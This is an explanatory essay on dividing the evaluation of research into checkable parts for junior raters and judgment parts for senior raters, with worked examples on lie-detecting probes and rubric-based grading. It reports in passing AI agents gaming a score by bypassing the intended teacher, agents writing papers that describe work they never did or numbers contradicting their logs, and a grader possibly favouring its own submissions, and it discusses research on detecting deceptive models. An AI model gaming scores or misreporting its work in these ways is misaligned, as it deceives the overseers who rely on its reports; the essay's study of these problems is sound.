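# Splitting the evaluation of research into parts that junior raters can judge

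## Why divide the evaluation of research between junior and senior raters?

Evaluating research means deciding whether a study is sound, whether it adds to what people knew, and whether anyone should build on it. Journals and conferences do this through peer review, in which an editor sends a manuscript to researchers in the same field, who read it, usually unpaid, and recommend whether to publish. Funders do much the same with proposals. An evaluation usually ends in a single verdict or score, but reviewers reach it by answering many smaller questions. Does the code run? Do the percentages in the table follow from the counts? Does the cited paper contain the claim attributed to it? Is the idea new? Was the problem a good one to choose?

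A component is a question about the research that raters answer separately. It is checkable if applying a stated procedure to the paper, code, data or sources can settle the answer. It is a judgment component if informed experts can look at the same evidence and still disagree, as they do about importance and novelty. Running code takes general training, while judging importance seems to take years in a field. Junior raters (students and early-career researchers with little experience in the field) would therefore take the checkable components, as would assisted raters, who work with an AI system or a checking tool. Senior raters, the experienced researchers whose time is scarce, would take the judgment components.

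### Why senior hours run out first

Reviewers were hard to find before AI systems could write papers, and the shortage has since grown. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. In one large submission system, researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over roughly the same years, so the total amount of reviewing probably held steady while demand grew. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that if each researcher produces k times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewer capacity stays fixed, the time available to check each one falls roughly as 1/k.

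Editors also can no longer use a manuscript's appearance to decide whether it deserves a careful reading. Achim cites evidence that among manuscripts written with AI help, those with more sophisticated prose are less likely to be published later, while the opposite is true of human-written ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, drew on 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that trustworthy evaluation is the binding constraint.

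In alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, AI agents already run whole series of experiments. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 a problem with a single numerical score. The score measured how much a strong model gained from a weaker teacher, from 0 (no better than the teacher) to 1 (as good as the strong model could possibly be). Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 total hours of research, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic inferred that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from generating ideas to evaluating them.

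Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set teams of five agents to reduce faults such as deception in small models. A search lasted up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods, far more than a person could check by rerunning them. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. One researcher would need almost four working weeks to spend an hour reading each method.

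In practice, expert ratings take about an hour per item. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to rate model-written research proposals in 45 sets of three. Four researchers rated each set, and for every five sets each of them spent 90 minutes rating alone and 60 minutes discussing disagreements with a partner. That comes to 90 researcher-hours, which yielded 92 usable comparisons after Baig and colleagues kept only the confident and clear preferences. A finished study, with code and data, takes longer to judge than a proposal.

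### How a rating becomes a reward

Ratings matter beyond the decision to publish because developers can train AI systems on them. People first rate a set of outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings of new outputs. The system under training then produces many outputs, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The raters are not needed for this later stage, so developers can use a fixed number of ratings to score a much larger number of outputs.

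Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with research ideas in *TIGER*. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings, then kept it fixed. A small language model wrote eight ideas per request, and training favoured those that scored well relative to the others. When the two researchers compared the results with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, one preferred the trained model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30, which are modest margins on small samples.

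In *TIGER*, a reward model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings ranked pairs of ideas the same way as the other researcher about 75% of the time. Models trained on the other researcher's own ratings did only slightly better (77% and 80%). Reward models trained on ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, matched the researchers' rankings 54% and 46% of the time, which is about chance. So one researcher could more or less stand in for the other, but this AI rater could not. *TIGER* has no data on whether a student can stand in for a professor.

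Training also teaches a system to repeat whatever the raters wrongly rewarded, whereas a journal reviewer who falls for good prose lets one weak paper through. Gu and colleagues warn that an idea generator can earn high scores with polished descriptions, repackaged literature or claims about experiments that nobody ran. They therefore had another model rewrite every idea in neutral words before scoring, and subtracted points for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work.

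Some developers who could not afford enough expert hours have used models instead. *IntelliAsk* (2026) describes a system that asks critical questions about research. Having people rate all 15,500 questions would have been costly and tiring, so a reward model trained on a set of human preferences rated them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), models extracted the rubrics (written lists of items for scoring a piece of work) from expert documents, and a model also did the grading. Splitting the evaluation keeps people as raters but changes which people answer which questions.

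An older worry is that even the best available ratings of alignment research are bad. Joshua Clymer, in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*, attributes this worry to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two critics of plans to automate the field. He sums it up as "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that people who do not know how to do the research will not grade it well, and an AI trained on their grades will repeat their mistakes. Clymer's answer is to have graders score how an agent handles evidence and uncertainty on questions where the graders have no fixed opinions, and to rely on those habits carrying over to harder questions. This already divides the evaluation, since the grader no longer has to know whether the conclusion is true. But it does not obviously produce work for juniors, because deciding whether an agent has found the important uncertainties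 also takes judgment.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Much of this discussion relies on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks drawn by Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains it in detail. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria. People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about how well someone has done it. Tasks lie on a spectrum between the two.

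Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People recognise a picture of a bus without trouble, though nobody can say exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues single out hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that 19th-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. Polling more physicists would not have helped, because they shared the same bias. In alignment, one such task is deciding what a laboratory test of honesty shows about a powerful model in use, since nobody can safely check by putting the model where it could do serious harm.

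In a post on X of 14 April 2026, Leike (2026) wrote that "most alignment research is not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating". Research taste is skill at telling which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Leike was explaining why Anthropic's nine agents worked on better ways for a weak teacher to supervise a strong student. The reason was that these methods might later let agents work on fuzzier problems, where people can supervise only weakly.

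Even there, parts of the evaluation were less crisp than the score. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and it told the strong model to pick that answer, bypassing the teacher. Anthropic's researchers detected and disqualified such entries. They also tried the agents' most effective method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no statistically significant improvement. A junior rater could have confirmed the agents' scores, but someone still had to think of asking whether the method would work anywhere else.

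An earlier essay of Leike's, *Alignment is not solved*, grants that research taste could become the bottleneck but adds that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research. Models could try many things and filter the findings afterwards, or researchers could write a rubric and refine it until it is hard to game. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, puts more weight on the scarcity of taste, arguing that the returns to senior researchers who have it rise sharply as research becomes easier to carry out. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because trying many things reduces the need for taste at the start of a project, but someone still needs it to filter the findings at the end.

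### What the proposal assumes

The case for splitting the evaluation rests on three separate claims, and good evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

Dividing the evaluation assumes that people can tell, before the rating starts, which parts are simple checks and which need judgment. "The code runs" seems safe to give to a junior rater. "The comparison is fair" may look like a check too, but the rater has to decide what a fair comparison would have been. Chen and colleagues separate the two kinds of work fairly cleanly. In their system, one model compares the write-up of each method with its code, and rejects the method if the code does anything materially different or if the write-up omits a detail that a reader would need to reproduce the run. People can then spend their time on whether the method deserves further work. The check still involves a little judgment, because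 the model has to decide which differences are material.

The proposal also works only if junior or assisted raters can judge the checkable components accurately. That depends on the raters and their tools, and they may fail even if the components are separated perfectly, because a question can have a definite answer that a particular rater lacks the time or background to find.

Finally, a rule or a person has to combine the judgments of the parts into an overall verdict, because a study can pass every check and be pointless, or fail a minor one and still matter a good deal. Bowkis and colleagues consider decomposition useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they doubt that existing methods can recombine parts whose uncertainties are correlated.

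### Agreement and accuracy

Studies of raters often measure reliability, which is how far raters agree with one another. The claim about junior raters concerns accuracy, which is how often their verdicts are right. Suppose two students check 100 papers to see whether the code reproduces the main result. Each student runs the script, compares its output with the number in the paper, and records a pass if the two match. In 25 of the papers, the script prints a number stored in a file instead of computing it. Both students pass all 25, so they agree on those papers but are wrong about every one.

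Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. If, of 100 papers, the students both pass 60, including 25 bad ones, both fail 20, and split on the other 20, their raw agreement is 80%. If all their other shared verdicts are right, their average accuracy is 65%: 55 correct shared verdicts, plus half of the 20 papers on which exactly one of them is right. Agreement does limit average accuracy on a yes-or-no question, because one rater must be wrong whenever the two differ. At 80% agreement, average accuracy can still be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

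Some agreement comes about by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each rater passed their usual share of papers, chosen at random. Each student passed 70 of the 100 papers, so p_e = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If nearly every paper passes, kappa can be low even when the raters rarely disagree.

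Krippendorff's alpha equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing, and can count ratings that are close on a scale as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. The intraclass correlation, which suits numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between the papers rather than from differences between raters or noise. It is higher for the average of several raters' scores than for a single rater's, so readers need to know which one a study reports.

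All of these measures are calculated only from the raters' verdicts, so they would not change if the 25 scripts had been genuine. Measuring accuracy requires a reference answer, a known correct answer to compare each verdict with. Someone can usually produce one for a checkable component, though this takes work. For a judgment component, the nearest substitute is often another expert's opinion, and "accuracy" then means agreement with that expert. For example, Baig and colleagues estimate the accuracy of experienced safety researchers on their comparisons at 77%, but this is how often other researchers' scores agreed with the preference of one confident rater per pair.

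## Which parts of an evaluation can be checked, and which need judgment?

Suppose an AI system writes a paper about a lie detector for language models, and claims in the abstract that the detector is 94% accurate and that it will keep working on future models. The detector is a simple classifier, often called a probe. It predicts whether a language model's reply is a lie by taking a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers the model produces as it processes text. The AI system tested the probe on 1,000 replies from one model, half of them labelled as lies, and the probe classified 940 correctly.

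This paper is invented, but *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) has similar figures, with 94% accuracy at telling simple true statements from false ones and 95% at detecting lies in more realistic settings. Asking a reviewer whether such a paper is "correct" combines several questions, some of which a student could settle in an afternoon while specialists still disagree on others.

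### Four tests for a checkable component

A component is checkable if it passes four tests:

- The right answer is fixed before anyone rates. A script either finishes or stops with an error, whatever the rater thinks of it.
- The evidence lies in the paper, code, data or cited source. Whether the probe will work on models that nobody has built may have a definite answer, but no rater can find it in the files.
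- Someone can write the procedure down, so that a stranger to the field could follow it and reach the same answer.
- The answer does not depend on knowing what the field already believes. Deciding whether a result is surprising does.

A component can pass all four tests and still be slow or difficult to check. Checking a long calculation by hand may take weeks. Some failures are also easier to fix than others. If a component only lacks a written procedure, a senior rater can write one and juniors can apply it to hundreds of papers. Instructions help much less when the component depends on knowledge of the field.

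### Code, numbers and citations

Junior raters can check whether a paper's code runs if the procedure states which software versions to install and how much they should try to fix before recording a failure.

Checking whether the code does what the text describes is a little harder. Suppose the test set, according to the text, leaves out questions the model cannot answer, but the script also drops every reply shorter than ten words. A junior rater who reads code can find the mismatch. Knowing whether it matters takes some experience with probes, although the rater could also put the short replies back and see whether the 94% changes.

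A rater can check the reported numbers against the script's output without using judgment if someone has already set a tolerance for rounding and random variation between runs, and if the script computes the numbers rather than printing stored ones.

Statistics recompute or they do not. With 940 correct out of 1,000, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points either way. But this formula treats the replies as independent. If the authors asked 50 questions and collected 20 replies to each, the probe may tend to get all 20 right or all 20 wrong. In the extreme case the sample is effectively 50, and the margin is about 6.6 points. A rater who only recomputed the printed formula would pass the paper. Noticing the problem takes training in statistics, though no experience with lie detection.

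A junior rater can check whether a cited work exists by searching for it, and can usually check whether it supports the claim by reading it. But even a number can be hard to check when versions of a work differ, so raters need a rule for which version counts. For example, the summary of *Truth is Universal* gives 95% accuracy in detecting realistic lies, while the conference slides give 93.8%, plus or minus 1.5 points, over 52 scenarios.

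A citation can also be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the invented paper cites *Truth is Universal* as evidence that probes detect lies reliably. In a later paper, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), Bürger, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues trained a probe on simple true and false statements, as the earlier work had done, and tested it on falsehoods that a model told while playing a character. The probe scored 0.63, and a version adapted to conversations scored 0.90. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random honest answer above a random lie, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rater who opened only *Truth is Universal* would not see these later results.

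### Baselines, measures and conclusions

A baseline is a simpler or older method that authors compare with their own. A rater can easily check whether a paper includes one. *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) applied a ten-item question sheet to 121 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. Of these papers, 91% did not compare their method with uninformed guessing, and only 55% compared it with the best existing method. Király and colleagues deliberately did not ask whether the comparisons were technically sound, but their sheet still refers to a "justified" gold standard and a "reasonable" alternative, and raters need judgment to apply either word.

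In the invented paper, a rater can find the uninformed baseline by counting. Half of the 1,000 replies are lies, so answering "lie" every time would score 50%. If only 60 had been lies, answering "honest" every time would have scored 94%. Choosing a strong competing method requires knowledge of recent work. It might be enough to ask the model whether it just lied, or to show the conversation to a second model, and a rater needs that knowledge to say which method is strongest. A rater without it can still run the method once it has been chosen.

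The next question is whether the measure captures the concept, which here means whether the test set contains lies or only false statements. A lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes to be false. A junior rater could look up all 500 "lies" and confirm that they are untrue, but that would not show whether the model believed them. A model that puts the Danube in Spain by mistake has not lied. If the test set is full of such mistakes, the results show at most that the probe detects false statements.

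In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they would need to evaluate such a detector. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice may only be acting on reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A model told to play a deceiver may only be following instructions. A prompt can also sometimes change what a model believes, so an answer that contradicts its earlier one may be sincere.

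A written rule makes the labelling of lies checkable, but whoever writes the rule must first judge what counts as a lie. In Liars' Bench, a dataset used in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply is a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. A junior rater can apply that rule. *Telling FIBS* (2026) sets intent aside and looks only for statements that the model believes to be false, but it concedes that it is hard to say in general what a model believes.

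Different rules can give different labels to the same reply. When a model playing a conspiracy theorist denies the Moon landing, von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie because the same model consistently gives the opposite answer in its ordinary role. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user sees the same false content either way. Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether such role-play involves any intent to deceive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) add evidence in *Did you lie?* that some models built for testing lie detectors may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

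Even with perfect labels, the probe may be responding to something other than lying. At first, every false answer in von Klinski and colleagues' data followed a prompt assigning a character, and every honest answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could have separated them by the prompt alone. When they put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, one earlier probe's score fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33, though some other probes' scores barely changed. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect scores for a probe trained on lies about one subject and tested on lies about others. But all its lie prompts shared a role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. A probe that had learned only to recognise the template could have scored just as well.

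A junior rater could test for this by training a classifier on the prompts alone, but someone has to think of that test first. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier generation of truth probes failed even on negated sentences. Von Klinski and colleagues tested cases where the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it, and nearly every earlier probe did worse than guessing. Their new probe passed all their tests, but they expect that other misleading cues remain. Raters can check for each known cue, but no procedure shows that the list of cues is complete.

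So the 94% can be right as arithmetic and wrong as a description of lie detection. Reviewers use "correct" for both.

Deciding whether the conclusion follows also has a part that can be checked and a part that needs judgment. A junior rater can list the models in the experiments, find only one, and report that the claim about future models goes further than the data. Judging how far a result on one model should carry over to a more capable one is among the hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

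### Novelty and importance

Whether anyone has already published the same experiment is a question of fact, but the evidence is scattered across the literature. A search can find the closest earlier papers, but someone then has to judge which differences matter. For example, the probes that von Klinski and colleagues compared are all linear classifiers, so an outsider might think they are the same idea. The researchers regard the choice of training data as the main difference between the probes, and that choice separated the probes that scored well from those that scored badly.

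The question of whether the work matters fails all four tests. The answer depends on what developers could do with the probe, what they could use instead, and which problems will seem pressing in a few years.

### Twelve questions about the lie detector

| Question | Who could answer it | What they would need | Judgment hidden in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the script run to the end? | Junior rater | Code, data, the listed software | How much repair to attempt |
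| Does it compute and print 94%? | Junior rater | The output and a tolerance | How much variation to allow |
| Does the code build the test set that the text describes? | Junior rater who reads code, or assisted rater | Paper and code side by side | Which differences matter |
| Does the margin of error recompute? | Junior rater | The counts and the formula | Whether the replies are independent |
| Do the cited papers exist and contain the stated figures? | Junior or assisted rater | Access to the papers | Whether the figures concern the same kind of lie |
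| Do the labels follow the stated rule? | Junior rater | The rule and a sample of replies | How to treat borderline replies |
| Are the replies lies, or only false statements? | Senior rater | The rule, and the model's answers in other settings | What counts as a model's belief |
| Could the probe be using another cue? | Senior rater to name cues, junior rater to test them | Code, data and computing time | Whether the list of cues is long enough |
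| Is the baseline fair? | Senior rater to choose a rival, junior rater to run it | The rival method's code | Which rival is strongest, and how much tuning it deserves |
| Will the probe work on future models? | Senior rater, with a junior rater's list of the models tested | Results on models of several sizes | How far the results carry over |
| Is the work new? | Senior rater, after a junior or assisted rater's search | The closest earlier papers | Which differences count as a contribution |
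| Does the work matter? | Senior rater | Knowledge of the field's problems and alternatives | The whole question |

Junior raters could take the first six questions, though each question needs a decision that a senior rater should make in advance. Junior and senior raters would work together on cues and baselines. A senior rater may need only minutes to name a suspicious cue that a junior rater may then spend days testing for.

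### Review forms that separate the questions

Some funders, journals and conferences already ask for separate ratings. In a 2023 review form, the computational linguistics conference ACL called soundness the "more objective" question and excitement the more subjective one.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, changed its review criteria for most research project grant applications due on or after 25 January 2025. Reviewers used to score five criteria. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, they give one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research, which covers significance and innovation, and another for rigor and feasibility. They also mark the team's expertise and resources as appropriate or as needing additions. NIH's training slides phrase the two scored criteria as "Should it be done?" and "Can it be done well?"

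Scoring rigor takes judgment. Reviewers decide whether the controls are appropriate and the sample is large enough, and they are told in the slides to focus on "important issues, not technical minutiae". Rating expertise also takes judgment, even though the answer is only yes or no, because the reviewer has to know what the project requires. NIH chose the yes-or-no format to limit the influence of reputation.

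NIH moved some administrative work from reviewers to its staff, citing complaints that policy compliance was taking up more of reviewers' attention and might distract them from scientific merit (NIH, 2023). Staff now review plans for sharing resources, applications from foreign organisations, and the use of certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Reviewers still assess the inclusion of different groups of participants and the timelines of clinical trials, but now as part of rigor and feasibility instead of under separate headings. NIH made this change because it wanted these treated as scientific questions instead of compliance. Anyone can check that an application contains an inclusion plan, but deciding whether the plan suits the study's aims requires understanding the study.

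Of the two scores, importance counts more. NIH's *Reviewer Guide* calls it the "primary driver" of the overall score, and the training slides tell reviewers to treat it as a cap. Weak methods can lower the overall score of an important project, but good methods cannot raise that of a moderately important one. In August 2026, NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* set out a plan to report three broad categories instead of overall scores, though applicants would still see the separate scores.

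The life-science journal eLife publishes ratings with each paper it reviews. Editors and reviewers choose a word for the significance of the findings, from "useful" to "landmark", and usually another for the strength of the evidence, from "inadequate" to "exceptional". The lower evidence grades depend on how well the data support the paper's own claims. For example, "incomplete" means that the main claims have only partial support. The higher grades depend on how the methods compare with the state of the art, so to assign them a rater needs knowledge of the field that the paper alone can't provide.

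The two ratings behave differently. Adamson, in *The eLife Model*, followed 2,051 articles from first to final version and found that the evidence rating rose for 43.8% of them and the significance rating for 20.3%. Adamson's explanation is that new experiments can strengthen a claim, but a study's implications depend on the question it started with. The higher ratings came from editors and reviewers reassessing work revised in response to reviews, however, so these ratings are not independent evidence that the papers improved.

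Readers also have trouble ranking eLife's terms. In *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary*, Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024) showed the terms without their definitions to 301 people, nearly all with doctorates, and asked them to rate hypothetical studies from 0 to 100. Only 20% put the significance terms in the intended order, and 15% did so for the evidence terms. "Solid" and "convincing", which are different grades, had median ratings of 74 and 75. With plainer evidence labels, from "very weak support" to "very strong support", 67% got the order right.

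## How is senior judgment written into a rubric, and what does it cost?

Reviewers who fill in an eLife or NIH form still have to decide what "solid" or "important" means for each paper. With a rubric, a senior rater makes more of these decisions in advance by listing what good work must contain, setting the tolerances and deciding how much each item counts. Other people or AI models then mark the items one by one. This saves senior time only if writing the rubric takes less of it than grading the work directly.

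### PaperBench's scoring trees

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is one of the most detailed attempts to write senior judgment into a rubric. The researchers told AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without looking at the original code, and wrote a rubric for grading each paper's reproduction. Each rubric is a tree that starts with a broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and branches into narrower ones. The researchers kept splitting requirements until they thought an expert who knew the paper could grade each item in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 such items, with 69 in the smallest tree and 1,963 in the largest.

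A grader marks each end item as pass or fail. An item can concern whether the agent's code appears to implement part of the method correctly, whether that code ran when the graders started it on a clean machine, or whether its output matches a finding in the paper. Reproducing a paper means matching its findings, so Starace and colleagues could have graded only the last kind of item. They added the other two to give partial credit.

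The writers also weight each requirement by hand according to its importance relative to its siblings, not its difficulty. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the calculation repeats up to the top of the tree.

Suppose someone tries to reproduce the made-up lie detector that is 94% accurate. The tree below, also made up, has one branch for the test set, with weight 1, and one for the probe, with weight 3.

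| Branch | Item | Kind | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | The code builds a set of 1,000 replies, half of them lies | Code | 1 | Pass |
| Test set | The script runs and saves the replies | Execution | 1 | Pass |
| Probe | The code trains the probe on the model's activations | Code | 2 | Pass |
| Probe | The script tests the probe and records its accuracy | Execution | 1 | Pass |
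| Probe | The recorded accuracy is within 1.5 points of 94% | Result | 3 | Fail |

The scores are then:

Test set = (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 1

Probe = (2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 0.5

Overall = (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.625

The attempt earns 62.5% even though it missed the paper's main result. If the last item had a weight of 1 instead of 3, the same verdicts would give the probe branch 0.75 and the whole attempt 81%. A junior rater could mark all five items, but whoever set the weights has already decided how much missing the main result matters.

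The same is true of real PaperBench scores. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours. Those attempts earned 72.4% of the credit available for writing code, 20.4% of that for running it and 8.9% of that for matching results. Someone who thinks a reproduction without results is worthless would have chosen other weights, and Starace and colleagues concede that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid.

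### What the rubrics cost

Two research engineers drafted each PaperBench rubric and colleagues reviewed it. One of the paper's original authors then checked and corrected it, and clarified points the paper left vague. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. Each rubric took many tens of hours on average, over several weeks.

The engineers drafted and the author mainly checked, so the author may have spent much less time than the total suggests. But the drafting was not junior work. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the quality they wanted, because the writer has to understand the paper deeply.

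An expert also needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, close to the time it took to write the rubric. A rubric that raters use once therefore saves little, and writing one is worthwhile only if many attempts or studies share it.

Starace and colleagues used an AI model to mark each attempt for about $66. They estimated that a human expert would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. To test the AI grader, they marked attempts at five papers by hand and compared the verdicts item by item. The model they chose, OpenAI's o3-mini from early 2025, agreed with the human verdict on about 83% of items, while random marking agreed on 48%.

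Starace and colleagues measured the AI grader's performance with the F1 score, which balances wrongly passing items against wrongly failing them. A perfect grader scores 1, and random marking scored a little under 0.5. The AI grader scored 0.94 on matching results, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code. A grader marks a result by comparing the output with a finding stated in the paper, but marking code requires working out whether an unfamiliar program does what a passage of text describes. Newer models would probably do better on all three, but a student is also likely to find code harder to mark than results.

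### The answer key does most of the work

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much a grader's ability matters once someone has written down the marking scheme. Six AI configurations (two relatively cheap models, each at three levels of reasoning effort) answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers, then had each configuration grade all eight sheets three times, which produced 3,456 grades.

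For model-written answers, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between graders explained 0.2%. The rest came from particular graders scoring particular answers more leniently. Letting a grader reason for longer changed the average grade by at most 0.6% of full marks. Six configurations of more expensive models gave nearly the same scores and were no more reliable.

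Lin then removed parts of the marking scheme for 12 of the questions and measured reliability with the intraclass correlation for a single grader. It was 0.880 with the full scheme and 0.888 with only the official answer, so the detailed criteria and levels had added nothing measurable. With neither, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The title credits the rubric, but Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, and nearly all the gain in reliability came from that answer.

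Without the key, graders could still work out the answers to a mathematics question and a civics question, and their scores separated the six writers as widely as before. On questions where graders needed the key to check anything, the gaps between writers shrank to about a third of their earlier size. On essays, the six writers' scores differed by at most 4% of full marks whatever guidance the graders had, including a 26-level scale. Lin could not tell whether the essays were equally good or the graders could not see the difference.

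Cheap graders were good enough in this experiment because a reference answer existed. New research has no reference answer, but a rater can produce one for some checkable components. A student who reruns a script or recomputes a margin of error is in the same position as the models grading the mathematics question. Nobody can derive a study's importance by rerunning or recomputing something, so a cheap grader asked about importance is closer to the models grading essays.

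However, Lin's graders are only loosely comparable to junior raters. They were AI models marking answers to exam questions, and no human examiner marked the same answers. The evidence that the grades were right as well as consistent comes from the two added sheets. The blank sheet always scored zero, and the sheet of official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

One way to make up for the missing answer key is to use finished research. PaperBench does this, since the published paper contains the results to match. In *PaperGym (2026)*, a model writes criteria for judging a research plan, partly from the research question alone and partly from the answer in a published paper. Developers can then train a system on problems with known answers. The weakness is that a good plan may not resemble the one used in the paper.

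### Rubrics for unsolved problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, wrote rubrics for research that nobody had done. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also stated the conditions that a successful follow-up would have to meet. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, turned their replies into task descriptions and rubrics. The scientists then made 112 edits to these, seven to eight per problem.

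Part of each rubric covers the scientist's conditions for success, and another part covers integrity, with items such as whether every number in the paper traces back to a logged run. Nine AI agents attempted all 15 problems, and none of the 135 submissions passed every item. Of these, 114 failed the integrity items, most often because the paper described work the agent had not done, did not match its own code or reported numbers that contradicted the records. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents. It passed the integrity items on 11 of its 15 submissions, more than any other agent, and may have favoured its own work.

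The scientists supplied no answers, but they had already chosen the problems and decided what would count as solving them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they replaced the question of whether a paper is good science with whether it is honest, complete and up to a standard that the scientist set. That standard has been only partly tested. The integrity items were enough to reject 84% of the submissions, and raters can apply them without judging whether the problem was worth solving. But no submission passed everything, so nobody knows whether one that did would satisfy the scientist.

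### Can AI write the rubric?

If writing rubrics takes most of the senior time, having AI write them would save that time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared AI-written rubrics with expert-written ones on 1,147 pairs of responses to general requests, including chat, coding and science questions. They picked hard pairs, such as those where the worse response was longer or better formatted. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no items for each request without seeing the responses. AI graders then tried to pick the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the experts' rubric.

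Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, chose correctly 56.4% of the time without a rubric, 58.0% with its own and 85.3% with the experts'. Across the seven models compared, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the experts' rubrics than with the models' own. Using more computing to generate additional rubrics left Gemini 3 Flash at around 57%, while two items from the experts' rubrics raised it to 75%.

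In one example, a user wanted Java code to translate every database query from one query language to another. The experts' rubric required the response to admit that covering every case was unrealistic. The model's rubric required particular software libraries that the user had not mentioned. Using the model's rubric, the AI grader accepted a response that falsely claimed to handle everything and rejected one that was honest about covering less.

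AI-written rubrics seem to work better for reproducing papers. In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of generating rubrics for this task with two models. Scores from the best version agreed with scores from the reference rubrics nearly as well as the human baseline did, but its items came only modestly closer to the reference items. The AI-written rubrics were often too fine-grained and too generous, and they adapted too little to a paper's field. *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* (2025) describes an earlier system that recovered 79% of PaperBench's end items. It mostly missed items that depended on figures or on information outside the main text, and 40% of its own items matched nothing in PaperBench.

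By contrast, none of the five methods that Zhang and colleagues examined recovered more than 54% of the experts' items. The studies used different matching rules, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the gap has a plausible explanation. A model can list the methods and results that a paper states, whereas Zhang and colleagues' experts also wrote down requirements that the request left unstated, such as being honest about an impossible task. A rubric for new research would need many such requirements.

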